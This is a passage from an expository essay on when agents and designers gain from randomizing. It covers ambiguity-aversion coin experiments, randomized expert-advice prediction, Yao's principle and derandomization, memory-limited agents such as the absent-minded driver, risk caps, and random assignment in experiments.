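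One reply is to have somebody else toss the coin. In Kuzmics and colleagues' experiments, an assistant drew the balls, showed them to everyone and only then tossed the coin, and the experimenters placed the subject's bet according to the result. This order also guarantees that the urn's contents are fixed before the toss. But the subject must be firmly committed to the coin's result, because a subject who could still change the bet after seeing the balls would name the color on display.

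The other reply is that the agent should score whole plans and stay with the best one. "Flip and obey" scores 0.5, and "Flip, then take the known urn" scores 0.49. The agent learns nothing about the urn from the coin, so neither score changes after the flip. The objection to this reply is that the agent has to accept a bet it rates at 0.3 while one it rates at 0.49 is available. Akita and Nakamura describe the conflict in general terms. An agent that likes early randomization may prefer a toss between g and h to a third option f, even though it ranks f above both. Whichever one it gets, it will then wish it had taken f. Agents averse to early randomization never face this conflict.

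The objection is serious for a person who acts alone and decides by flipping a coin. It is much weaker for a designer who chooses a program's rule in advance, because the designer can evaluate the whole plan and the program never has to reconsider it.

People differ in whether they judge a whole plan or each act separately. Experimenters often ask a subject several questions and pay for one picked at random. Subjects who treat the session as a single plan then have a hedge like Raiffa's. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon 2022) reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the session as a single plan, while the other half treated each question separately.

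Kuzmics and colleagues avoided this complication by giving each of 364 students a single choice that paid $10 if they won. Some could choose only a color, and others could also choose the coin. Before deciding, some students watched a video explaining that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out. Others watched one explaining that, once the coin has landed, nobody can state the chance of winning, and some watched both.

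| Videos watched | Known urn, when there was no coin option | Known urn, when there was a coin option | Coin, when there was a coin option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| The case for the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

After hearing both arguments, students chose the known urn far more often when they had no coin option. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35% of people would want a device that commits them to a random choice, because they can't satisfactorily make and keep one themselves. They added this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. No standard theory of ambiguity aversion explains the 23% who chose a 49% chance over a 50% one. The earlier experiments they review mostly found that few subjects chose to hedge. Those experiments also found that subjects didn't care whether the coin was flipped before or after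 the ball was drawn. The order matters a great deal in the theories, so either most people assume the urn's contents are fixed or they don't follow the argument.

### Learning from experts without a prior

Unlike the urn problem, which involves one decision and no feedback, *prediction with expert advice* involves many decisions, and the agent can learn which sources to trust. Suppose that every morning 16 analysts each predict whether a share price will rise or fall. The agent hears their predictions, makes its own, and then sees what happened. It assumes nothing about how the price moves or which analysts are good. It wants a guarantee on how many mistakes it will make relative to the best analyst, who will have made m mistakes by the end.

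Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's *weighted majority algorithm* starts every expert with a weight of 1. Each day it adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. It then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. The randomized version updates the weights the same way but picks each answer with probability proportional to its total.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* sets out both proofs. With n experts, the total weight W starts at n. Whenever the deterministic version errs, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, W is at most n(3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, because the best expert alone has that much left. Therefore

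(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

For the randomized version, let Fₜ be the share of the weight behind the wrong answer on day t. This is also the chance of a mistake that day, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the Fₜ. The halving multiplies the total weight by 1 − Fₜ/2, so

(1/2)^m ≤ n(1 − F₁/2)(1 − F₂/2)⋯

Taking logarithms and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is at least x gives

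E[M] = ΣFₜ ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

If the best of 16 experts makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic algorithm makes at most about 58 and the randomized algorithm at most about 33, averaged over its random draws. For a given sequence of prices, the randomized algorithm's number of mistakes has a standard deviation of at most about 6.

An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose nine analysts with equal weights predict a rise, seven predict a fall, and the price falls. The deterministic version is certain to be wrong, and the total weight drops only from 16 to 11.5. The randomized version learns just as much but had only a 56% chance of being wrong. If 15 analysts had predicted the rise, its chance of being wrong would have been 94%, but the total weight would have dropped to 8.5. Its chance of error is always proportional to how much it learns from the outcome, whereas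 the deterministic version can be certain to err even when it learns relatively little.

No deterministic rule, however clever, could match the randomized forecaster's guarantee. Suppose that one of the 16 analysts always says "rise" and another always says "fall". Over 41 days, one of these two is wrong at most 20 times. Traders who know a deterministic forecaster's rule can work out its prediction each morning and push the price the other way, making it wrong on all 41 days. The randomized forecaster's expected number of mistakes is still at most 33, provided the traders don't see its draw before they act. Predicting by a fair coin flip would give an expected 20.5 mistakes on this sequence.

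*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) establishes how much randomizing helps in general against an adversary that sees the forecaster's probabilities but not its draws. The best randomized method makes about half as many mistakes as the best deterministic one, apart from smaller terms. It can't make fewer than half as many, because a deterministic forecaster can copy its probabilities and always give the likelier answer. That forecaster errs only on days when the randomized method had at least an even chance of erring, so it makes at most twice as many mistakes on average. This difference can decide whether a forecaster is worth having. If the worst-case error rate is 25% with randomizing, it is 50% without, which is no better than guessing.

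As in the urn example, the forecaster flips a coin because it cannot split its choice. Filmus and colleagues define the forecaster's loss as the distance between its stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If the forecaster can act on a fraction, say by holding a position in proportion to the analysts' weights, and its actual loss equals that distance, the bound of 33 applies even if it doesn't randomize.

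### What the smaller bound is worth

Yudkowsky accepts both proofs but denies that the randomized version predicts better. The algorithm's predictions don't affect how the weights change, so randomizing doesn't help it explore. Drawing an answer in proportion to the weights resembles the mistake of betting on blue 70% of the time because 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue. That strategy wins only 58% of the time, while always betting on blue wins 70%. The bounds of 58 and 33 mistakes are upper limits, so they don't determine how many mistakes either version makes on an ordinary problem.

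He also points out that the deterministic version reaches its limit only in a very hostile world. Every mistake must come on a day when barely half of the weight was wrong, and whenever the algorithm is right, all of the experts must be right too, so that it learns nothing. The randomized version has a better limit only while its draws stay hidden, as his example of the copied random bits showed. Yudkowsky predicts that on real problems, where the environment is seldom "an adversarial telepath", the deterministic version will do better as long as some of the experts beat chance.

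The Bayesian argument against randomizing is provably right for at least one kind of environment. *On Bayes Methods for On-Line Boolean Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza, 1998) considers outcomes produced by picking one expert at random and then reversing each of that expert's predictions with a fixed probability. The best possible forecaster for such outcomes is the deterministic weighted majority algorithm, with a penalty that depends on the reversal probability. If that probability is one third, the right penalty is to halve the weights of experts that err. On a day when 75% of the weight is behind "rise", the deterministic version then errs 41.7% of the time and the randomized version 45.8%. An agent whose prior is correct accepts this higher error rate in exchange for the randomized version's better guarantee.

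The same result weakens the contrast between Bayesian methods and methods with worst-case guarantees. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derive their algorithms from a prior, then prove limits on the algorithms' mistakes for every sequence, including those the prior makes very unlikely. But some priors are safer than others. Their *binomial weighting* algorithm assumes that the best expert makes at most a given number of errors. It has a better mistake limit than weighted majority when that assumption holds, but can fail when the best expert makes more errors.

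Defenders of worst-case guarantees argue that a software component should come with a guarantee that holds for any input, because other people will use it in settings its designer never saw. A guarantee that holds only if the inputs follow a certain distribution is hard to use, partly because nobody can check that condition by looking at one input. The condition also carries over to other programs. If program A passes data to B, and B to C, then a condition on C's inputs becomes a condition on B's, and then on A's. To get guarantees that hold for any input, these defenders are willing to give up a fully Bayesian approach for some problems.

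This argument is a good reason to want a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the guarantee has to come from randomizing. The deterministic algorithm's guarantee also covers every input, and its limit of 58 always holds, not just on average. Randomizing lowers the limit from 58 to 33, which matters only if outcomes can be systematically unfavorable to the forecaster's particular rule. Yudkowsky is right that this seldom happens by accident, but it can happen without a telepath. Other traders could watch the forecaster's record and profit from its mistakes, or a hidden pattern in the data could happen to match the rule. If nothing of that kind is plausible, doubt about the prior is a reason to use an algorithm with a guarantee and follow its majority vote.

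An agent that only partly trusts its prior can use it and keep the guarantee by adding the prior's forecast as a seventeenth expert. If that forecast errs only 10 times, the randomized algorithm's expected number of mistakes is at most about 20. If the prior is worthless and the best analyst errs 20 times, the limit is still about 33. The deterministic algorithm also guarantees limits in these two cases, but they are higher, at about 34 and 58.

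## When time, memory or a risk limit binds

The Bayesian proof puts no limit on how long an agent can spend finding its best action, how much it can remember, or which actions it may take. Real agents face all three limits. Some give even an agent with a perfect prior a reason to randomize, though limited time is a weaker reason than limited memory.

### Random algorithms and random inputs

*Quicksort* is a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one item, called the pivot, and compares every other item with it to split the list into smaller and larger items. It then repeats this on each part until nothing is left to split. If the pivot is always the first item, a list of 1,000 items in random order takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. A list already in order takes 499,500, because the pivot is always the smallest item left, so each round removes only the pivot.

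Sorted lists are common, so programmers often pick the pivot at random. The average is then about 11,000 for every list. The two averages are equal, but the first is taken over possible list orders and is correct only if lists arrive in random order. The second is taken over the program's own random draws, so it holds for any list, as does the mistake limit of the randomized weighted majority algorithm. An agent that knows its lists arrive in random order gains nothing from random pivots.

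Even an agent that doesn't know this can do without them. Merge sort, a fixed method that sorts small pieces and then combines them, sorts 1,000 items in at most 8,977 comparisons. Programmers still use quicksort because it needs little extra memory and runs fast in practice.

The computer scientist Andrew Yao connected the two kinds of average in 1977. Let c(A, x) be the number of steps that a fixed algorithm A takes on input x. Let D be a set of probabilities over the inputs of a given size, and R a set of probabilities over fixed algorithms. *Yao's principle* states that

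max over D of min over A of E[c(A, x)] = min over R of max over x of E[c(A, x)],

where x is a draw from D on the left and A is a draw from R on the right. The left side is the average time of the best fixed algorithm when the inputs come from the hardest distribution and the designer knows that distribution. The right side is the best guarantee that a random algorithm can give for every input. This is the minimax theorem again, with the input in the role of the opponent.

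Suppose that five of ten closed boxes contain a prize and an agent must find one prize. Opening the boxes in a fixed order can take six openings, because the first five may be empty. A random order takes 11/6, or about 1.83, on average, wherever the prizes are. By Yao's principle, no random method can have a lower worst-case average, because every fixed order takes 1.83 openings on average when the prizes are placed at random. An agent with a prior over inputs can still, as in the Bayesian proof, find some fixed algorithm that is at least as fast on average as any random one.

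### Whether fast algorithms need randomness

That fixed algorithm may be hard to find and may differ for each input size. Computer scientists therefore ask whether randomness ever makes an infeasible problem feasible. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input's length, n, in steps. *BPP* is the corresponding class for programs that use random bits and are right at least 99% of the time on every input. If P = BPP, a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time any yes-or-no problem that a randomized one can, though it might take n⁶ steps where the randomized one takes n².

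The best-known problem that might separate the two classes is testing whether a formula always equals zero, as (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² does. Multiplying out a large formula can produce an astronomical number of terms, so a random program substitutes random numbers for the variables instead. If a formula of degree 20 isn't always zero, and each variable gets a random whole number from 1 to 2,000, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma the result is zero at most 1% of the time. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that random programs can therefore run the test in polynomial time. No fixed substitution works for every formula, because some formula that isn't always zero will equal zero at that point.

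Leonard Adleman showed in 1978 that good fixed choices nevertheless exist. Running a randomized program repeatedly and taking the majority answer can reduce its chance of error on each input of n bits to below 1 in 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so a randomly chosen string of bits causes an error on fewer than one of them on average. Some string must therefore work for all of them. A programmer who had that string could write it into the program and stop randomizing for inputs of that length. No one knows whether one deterministic program can handle every length without taking too long.

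According to Icard, most researchers believe that P = BPP, but the question was still open in November 2026. A proof would supply a fast deterministic test for whether a formula is identically zero, but *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), published that month, treats such a test as an unproved hypothesis. Even a modest improvement on the best known deterministic test for one restricted kind of formula would settle one of two other open problems. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise assumes BPP = P in one of its theorems.

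Recent results fit that belief. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a deterministic method for quickly pairing up two groups of people using many processors in parallel, which resolves a question from the 1980s. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found the first deterministic algorithm that computes, in time proportional to the size of the input, the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points. Previously, only a randomized algorithm was that fast. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas.

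OpenAI also proved L = RL = BPL, the counterpart of P = BPP for memory, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) links to a version in the proof checker Lean. Random bits therefore don't enlarge the set of problems that programs can solve when their memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Randomness may still help agents with little memory, because the theorem covers programs that can reread their input as often as they like and get more memory for longer inputs. An agent watching events unfold may see each one only once, with a fixed amount of memory.

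### Too little memory to follow the best rule

Icard illustrates the effect of a small memory with a problem from Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover's 1970 work. A coin lands on heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. An agent watches the flips and guesses the rate after each one. Its memory has only two states, so it can carry only its current guess from one flip to the next.

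For the first 240 flips or so, the best fixed machine starts with the guess "99%", switches to "90%" at the first tails, and never switches back. But either coin will eventually produce a tails, and after that the machine guesses "90%" whichever coin it has. In the long run, the best fixed two-state machine guesses "99%" after every heads and "90%" after every tails, and is right 54.5% of the time.

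The best random machine also switches to "90%" at any tails. After each heads, however, it returns to "99%" with probability

√[(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.0335.

If the coin is the 99% one, the machine leaves the right guess with probability 0.01 per flip and returns to it with probability 0.99 × 0.0335 = 0.0332. It therefore spends 0.0332/(0.0332 + 0.01), or 76.8%, of its time on the right guess. The same calculation gives 76.8% for the 90% coin.

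| Chance of a right guess | 30 flips | 100 flips | 200 flips | 500 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch at the first tails, never back | 84.9% | 68.3% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| Guess from the last flip | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Random machine | 79.3% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 76.8% |

After a tails, the random machine takes about 30 heads on average to switch back. That wait is useful because tails come about 10 flips apart with one coin and 100 apart with the other. A fixed machine would have to count the heads to wait that long, which it can't do with only two states. The random machine takes more than 58 flips to overtake the machine that never switches back.

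An agent can't get the same benefit by picking one of the fixed two-state machines at random before the first flip. Its chance of being right would be an average of theirs, so after 500 flips it could not exceed 54.5%. The random machine makes a new draw after each heads. Someone could make all those draws in advance and write them down, and some such list would do at least as well as the random machine, as the Bayesian proof implies. But the agent would have to count flips to know which entry on the list came next. The game theorist Harold Kuhn proved in 1950 that an agent that remembers everything can replace draws made along the way with a single draw at the start. This replacement may not be possible for an agent without that memory.

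The same thing happens at the stop signs from the first section. Icard imagines a driver who will pass 35 of them, with the same risk of a ticket at each as before. Wear on the brakes compounds, so stopping K times adds a loss of 1.1ᴷ. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three, for an average loss of 27.1. A driver with no memory of earlier signs loses 28.1 by always stopping and 70 on average by always skipping. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 reduces that driver's average loss to 27.4, which closes most of the gap between always stopping and the best plan.

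Pigeons may make a similar substitution. In an experiment that Icard describes, they earned food by pecking left and right keys so that every short sequence came up equally often. When the sequences were two pecks long, the birds learned to repeat left-left-right-right, which is a perfect solution. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight pecks long, and no bird learned it. Nearly all pecked in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Memory may not be the whole explanation, since the longer pattern is also harder to discover.

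Icard's last example is less convincing. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different customers come in over a year without keeping a list of them. The owner can use a random function to assign each customer a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest. Repeat visits don't change this number, and with D different customers it will typically be near 1/D. No fixed method with so little memory gives a good estimate for every possible sequence of customers. But the owner draws the function once, before anyone arrives, and is therefore choosing at random among fixed methods. If the owner had a prior over the sequences, some fixed function would do just as well on average. Drawing the function at random gives a guarantee for every input, as randomizing does in quicksort.

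### Places that look alike

Too little memory also causes trouble when an agent can't tell where it is. Suppose three rooms stand in a row, with the exit in the middle one. A robot starts in one of the end rooms, which look identical, and it remembers nothing. If its rule is "go right", it escapes from the left room in one move but bumps into the wall of the right room forever. "Go left" has the opposite problem. Flipping a coin once to choose between the rules still leaves the robot trapped half the time.

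If the robot flips a coin before every move, it escapes from either room in two moves on average, and within ten moves 99.9% of the time. Knowing the exact odds of starting in each room changes the best probabilities, but the robot still needs to randomize. If it starts in the left room 80% of the time, it should go right with probability 2/3, which lets it escape in 1.8 moves on average. Researchers call such a problem *partially observable*, and a rule that depends only on what the agent currently sees is a *memoryless policy*.

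In the *absent-minded driver* problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, the two places that look alike lie on the same journey. A driver on a highway will pass two identical exits and, on reaching one, can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A fixed rule earns 0 if it says "exit" and 1 if it says "continue". If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, he earns on average

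4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 1.33.

The puzzle is whether he should keep to this plan once he reaches an exit. Under the plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he might put the chance that he is at the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he holds that figure fixed, the best new p to use at both exits is 1/3. But a driver who always used 1/3 would average only 1, the same as one who never exits. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit in front of him. If he will use 2/3 at the other exit, then exiting and continuing now both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Their answer is better because it matches what the driver controls.

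In a simpler problem, two copies of a program must each output 0 or 1, and they win only if their outputs differ. If the program is deterministic and both copies get the same input, they always lose. If each copy flips its own coin and outputs the result, they win half the time. The coin helps because it gives the copies inputs that can differ, and any input that does differ will work. For example, if the copies have serial numbers 0 and 1 and each outputs its own number, they always win.

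### A cap on expected risk

An agent with plenty of time and memory may still have a reason to randomize if its designer limits its risk. Suppose the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 that has a 10% chance of causing harm. The designer caps the chance of harm at 5%. Without randomizing, the agent must take the safe action and earn 1. If it takes the risky action with probability m, it earns 1 + m on average and causes harm with probability 0.1m. The cap is met when m is at most 0.5, so the agent can earn up to 1.5 on average.

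The Bayesian proof still holds in the sense that the risky action alone, worth 2, beats the mixture. But the cap rules out taking that action with certainty, while allowing a mixture that includes it. In a *constrained decision problem*, the agent maximizes expected utility while keeping the expected value of some other quantity under a limit. With one such limit, the best mixture never needs more than two actions, and with k limits, never more than k + 1.

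Designers of learning systems often limit expected cost because doing so is convenient. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that expected cost is linear in how often a system takes each action in each situation, so standard methods can find the best policy when the environment's behavior is known. They warn that such a limit may fail to control rare, very costly events. A 1% chance of losing 100 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 1. They instead propose a *chance constraint*, which requires the total cost over a whole run to stay below a threshold with high probability. This constraint would distinguish the two losses, but it doesn't by itself remove the reason to randomize. In the earlier example, where harm either happens or doesn't, limiting the expected amount of harm is the same as limiting its probability.

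Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on why the designer chose 5%. The figure may be a budget, such as no more than 50 expected harms in 1,000 uses. Alternating between the two actions meets this budget as well as flipping a coin does, since 500 risky actions cause 50 harms on average. By the same-frequency test, the coin has no advantage over alternating unless the danger varies in step with the schedule. If some uses gain more from the risky action than others, the designer should save it for those uses instead of alternating or flipping a coin.

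The designer may instead have meant that no user should face more than a 5% chance of harm. Every user is within this cap before the coin flip, but half of them face a 10% chance afterwards. A system that rechecked the cap after the flip would refuse the risky action. If the cap applies to each action after the flip, only the safe action remains and there is nothing to randomize.

A designer who can say how bad the harm is doesn't need the cap. If each harm subtracts h from the payoff, the risky action is worth 2 − 0.1h, which is more than 1 only when h is below 10. The system should therefore always take the risky action when h is below 10 and never take it when h is above 10. The mixture is useful only as a tie-break at exactly 10. A 5% cap on each decision is also a poor safeguard against harm that must not happen even once. Over 100 independent decisions at that level of risk, the chance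 of at least one harm is 99.4%. A limit on the whole run, like Lu and Yi's, at least applies to the total risk.

### Giving the agent what it lacks

Where poor memory is the reason to randomize, adding a little memory often does more than the coin did.

| Problem | Best fixed rule without it | Random rule without it | Fixed rule with added memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two coins, after 500 flips | 54.5% right | 76.8% right | 77.8% right |
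| Three rooms | Trapped half the time | 2 moves on average | 1.5 moves on average |
| Absent-minded driver | 1 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 35 stop signs | −28.1 | −27.4 | −27.1 |

The robot needs to remember only that its first move failed, and the driver only that he has passed an exit. For the coins, 11 memory states can record whether any tails came up in the last ten flips, and a machine that guesses "90%" whenever one did slightly outperforms the two-state random machine. With 26 states, the same method covers the last 25 flips and is right 85.3% of the time. Hellman and Cover's result still applies at these sizes, so a random machine with the same number of states could do better still. But an agent with enough memory to count every flip gains nothing by randomizing.

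Better information can replace memory. A sign at each exit would let even a forgetful driver earn 4. Most software can easily store a counter or a few past observations, so a designer should try adding memory before adding random choices. Randomizing is more useful when memory can't be added or when the designer withholds it on purpose, as in one proposal for training agents about shutdown. If the designer is considering randomizing because of a cap on expected risk, they should first try to replace the cap with a penalty for harm, a limit on total risk across uses or a limit on each action.

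## Assigning treatments in an experiment

Experimenters testing a drug or a teaching method usually have enough time and memory to follow any plan, but regulators and journals still expect them to choose at random who gets the treatment. The Bayesian proof implies that an experimenter who trusts a prior could learn at least as much from some fixed assignment as from a random one.

In an example from Icard, an experimenter has four participants and is certain that, apart from the treatment, only one attribute could affect the outcome. Participants A and B have it, and C and D don't. The experimenter will treat two people and use the other two as a control group. Of the six ways to do this, four put one person with the attribute in each group, and two put A and B in the same group.

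Suppose the treatment raises a score by 2 points and the attribute raises it by 10. Each of the four balanced assignments gives a difference of exactly 2 between the groups' averages. If A and B both get the treatment, the difference is 12, and if neither does, it is −8. The experimenter should rule out those two assignments. Drawing lots among the other four is no better or worse than any other way of picking one.

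But the experimenter may be wrong to feel certain. Suppose A and C share a second attribute that nobody has noticed. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated effect when one or both attributes add 10 points.

| Way of assigning the treatment | Only the known attribute matters | Only the hidden attribute matters | Both matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C against B and D, with a coin to decide which pair gets the treatment | 0 | 100 | 100 |
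| Random choice among the four balanced assignments | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Random choice among all six assignments | 33 | 33 | 67 |

Balancing the known attribute and randomizing the rest has the smallest worst-case error of the three. *Optimal a priori balance in the design of controlled experiments* (Kallus, 2017) quotes a maxim with the same advice, which statisticians credit to George Box: "block what you can; randomize what you cannot".

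A Bayesian can reply that if A and D were as likely to share the hidden attribute as A and C, the expected squared error of the fixed split in the table would also be 50, and the random choice would gain nothing. Randomizing is better only if something might connect the hidden attribute to the split that the experimenter picked. An experimenter who pairs up the two healthiest-looking people, perhaps without noticing, creates such a connection.

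### The dispute over randomized trials

*Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2016) credits R. A. Fisher with the first detailed program for randomizing experiments, published in 1926. Fisher later argued that nobody could list every difference that might affect a result, because the uncontrolled causes are "always strictly innumerable". Random assignment tends to spread even the causes nobody has thought of across the groups. If 10 of 20 participants have some trait, a random split into two equal groups puts at least seven of those 10 in the same group 18% of the time. With 200 participants, half of whom have the trait, an equally lopsided split happens less than once in a million draws.

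The philosopher John Worrall, whom Icard cites as a critic of randomized experiments, objected that if the possible causes are innumerable, as Fisher held, some will be unbalanced in any particular draw. That is true, but the distortion in the result depends on the combined effect of all the causes, and many small imbalances partly cancel. Random assignment lets the experimenter use the variation in scores within each group to estimate how large that combined effect is likely to be.

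Randomization also provides a test that requires no theory about the participants. Suppose four of eight people get a treatment, and all four outscore everyone in the control group. If the treatment did nothing, each person would have had the same score in either group. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and only this choice and its reverse give a gap this large, so the draw alone had a 2.9% chance of producing one. This calculation requires all 70 choices to have been equally likely. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (Kallus, 2020) points out that the test is useless if the experimenter fixes one split and flips a coin to decide which half to treat. If the treatment did nothing, both results of the flip would give a gap of the same size, so no gap would be surprising.

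Bayesian critics reply that an experimenter who cares about balance should create it. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that assigning people deliberately, using what the experimenter knows about them, removes the risk of a bad draw. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg show that a Bayesian may not even want balance. They imagine a school superintendent who has always believed that family background determines children's test scores, but has begun to wonder whether schooling does. She can place one child in a private school and one in a public school. She would learn most by sending a poor child to the private school and a privileged child to the public one, because under her old theory it would be very surprising if the poor child did much better. A lottery might make the opposite assignment, which would teach her very little.

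The design is much less useful if she has to persuade a colleague who thinks that private schools don't help poor children but that public schools harm privileged ones. If the poor child does better, the colleague can argue that public school harmed the privileged child.

Kadane and Seidenfeld distinguish experiments to learn, which inform the experimenter, from experiments to prove, which are meant to convince somebody else. Icard notes that in an experiment to prove, the other party usually finds out how the experimenter assigned the treatments before reaching a verdict. The verdict then depends on the method of assignment, so the Bayesian proof doesn't apply, and even a committed Bayesian may have good reason to randomize. Donald Rubin argued in an influential 1978 paper that random assignment protects against misguided priors, a reason that also applies to experiments to learn.

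### Convincing an audience

Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, combine both reasons in one model. An experimenter tests a policy on N people and then adopts it for the whole population or for nobody. Each person either succeeds or fails, and the payoff u is the population's average success rate. The experimenter has a prior h₀, and the members of an audience have other priors, which form a set H. The experimenter picks a way of assigning people and a rule for turning results into a policy, so as to maximize

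λ E_h₀[u] + (1 − λ) min over h in H of E_h[u].

Here λ is the weight the experimenter gives to h₀. The remaining weight goes to the audience member whose prior gives the lowest expected payoff, as in the maxmin rule for bets on the urn. The audience can also represent the experimenter's own doubts.

If an audience member were sure that everybody would fail under either policy, the experiment would be pointless, because no result could improve the choice. The model therefore includes an assumption called *limited extrapolation*. Suppose the experimenter uses any fixed assignment and learns each participant's exact success rate in their assigned group. The assumption requires that at least one of the most pessimistic audience members would still expect the policy chosen on this evidence to fall short of the best policy by at least ξ on average.

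Suppose that a fixed assignment treats 50 of 100 people. One audience member believes that each person has a 50% chance of success with or without the treatment, except that the 50 people in the control group would either all succeed or all fail if treated, with equal probability. Treating the whole population would then give a success rate of 75% or 25%, and treating nobody would give 50%. A policymaker who knew which case was true would choose the better policy and average 62.5%. But the experimenter never treats the control group, so the results can't show which case is true, and either policy averages 50%. The shortfall is 12.5 percentage points, so ξ is 1/8.

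The audience in this example includes a similar skeptic for every possible half of the participants. Random assignment addresses all their objections because it puts about 25 of any 50 people in the treatment group. About 75% of the treatment group succeeds in the good case and about 25% in the bad case, compared with about 50% of the control group. With 100 participants, choosing the policy with the higher success rate picks the wrong one about 0.3% of the time, and the population's resulting success rate averages 62.4%.

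The model recommends a fixed assignment when λ is 1. For almost any prior under which every participant adds useful information, one fixed assignment is strictly better than randomizing, and it remains the best choice if the audience gets a little weight. Randomizing wins when the sample is large enough. A standard trial treats a random half of the participants and adopts the policy if they do at least as well as the rest. Under any prior, its average payoff is within 1/√N of the best possible. Every fixed assignment loses more than (1 − λ)ξ, however large the sample. Randomizing is therefore certain to be better once

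1/√N < (1 − λ)ξ.

With ξ at 1/8, this happens above 256 participants if the experimenter and the audience have equal weight, and above 6,400 if the audience has a weight of one tenth. These thresholds are cautious, because the formula allows for a loss of 0.1 in the example with 100 participants, where the random trial lost about 0.001.

Banerjee and colleagues find the same pattern in practice. Early drug trials that check for toxicity are small, and researchers don't randomize them. Companies that compare advertisements online only have to convince themselves, but they still randomize because they have so many observations.

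This result depends heavily on the limited-extrapolation assumption, which requires an audience member who suspects that the people left untreated are exactly the ones who would respond differently. That suspicion is far-fetched if the experimenter has chosen carefully among unremarkable people, but reasonable if the assignment follows a pattern. In a well-known study, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer assigned schools to treatments in alphabetical order within administrative units, and Angus Deaton criticized them for it. A later paper defended their precautions. Alphabetical order loses the guarantee under the same-frequency test. It has the same frequencies as a random draw, but a school's name might be related to its language or region.

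The main conclusion holds without the assumption if the experimenter measures regret, the gap in success rate between the chosen policy and the better one, instead of the success rate itself. A skeptic who expects everyone to fail is then no obstacle, because they expect no regret from either policy. Banerjee and colleagues show that in this case, any experimenter who gives the audience some weight should randomize once the sample is large enough, even if the audience holds every possible prior.

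### Who moves first

These results depend on the order of moves in a game that Kallus describes. The experimenter announces the probabilities of the possible assignments, nature picks the participants' likely outcomes to make the estimate as bad as possible, and then the experimenter draws an assignment. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, they would serve as the experimenter's prior, and the Bayesian proof would apply. Banerjee and colleagues report that in Kasy's model nature sees the draw before it moves, which makes randomizing as useless as it was for Ann when Bob could see her coin.

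Kasy's order of moves describes the participants poorly, because they don't change their responses to a drug to thwart the experimenter. It better describes a critic who reads the finished study. Banerjee and colleagues accept that people with different priors may agree on a random procedure beforehand and then object to the assignment it produces. An experimenter can therefore promise such an audience only that the procedure is sound, and should get their approval of it before making the draw.

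Kallus proves that the pattern in the four-person table is general under the first order of moves. The proof covers designs that divide n people equally and give each half the same chance of getting the treatment. If the experimenter knows nothing about how outcomes depend on people's traits, choosing at random among all the equal divisions has the smallest worst-case variance. Fixing one division and flipping a coin to decide which half is treated can have a variance n − 1 times as large. With four people the factor is three, as with the errors of 100 and 33 in the table's second column of results.

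Kallus also constructs a larger case, in which the division that best balances a measured trait separates all the high outcomes from the low ones. With 128 people, the variance is 0.03 under complete randomization, 0.06 under randomization within matched pairs, and 4 under the best-balanced division. He admits that the case looks contrived, but adds that anyone who calls it contrived must already have a view about how traits affect outcomes.

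Experimenters usually have some idea of how outcomes depend on the traits they measure. William Gosset, who published as "Student", thought it pedantic to go ahead with a random arrangement of farm plots known to be misleading, such as one that gave a treatment most of the fertile ground. Kallus's method uses such knowledge to limit the outcomes included in its worst-case analysis. If the experimenter knows exactly how outcomes depend on the measured traits, a single well-balanced division is best. If two or more traits may matter by unknown amounts, the design with the best worst-case performance generally draws at random from several well-balanced divisions.

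### Redrawing until the groups balance

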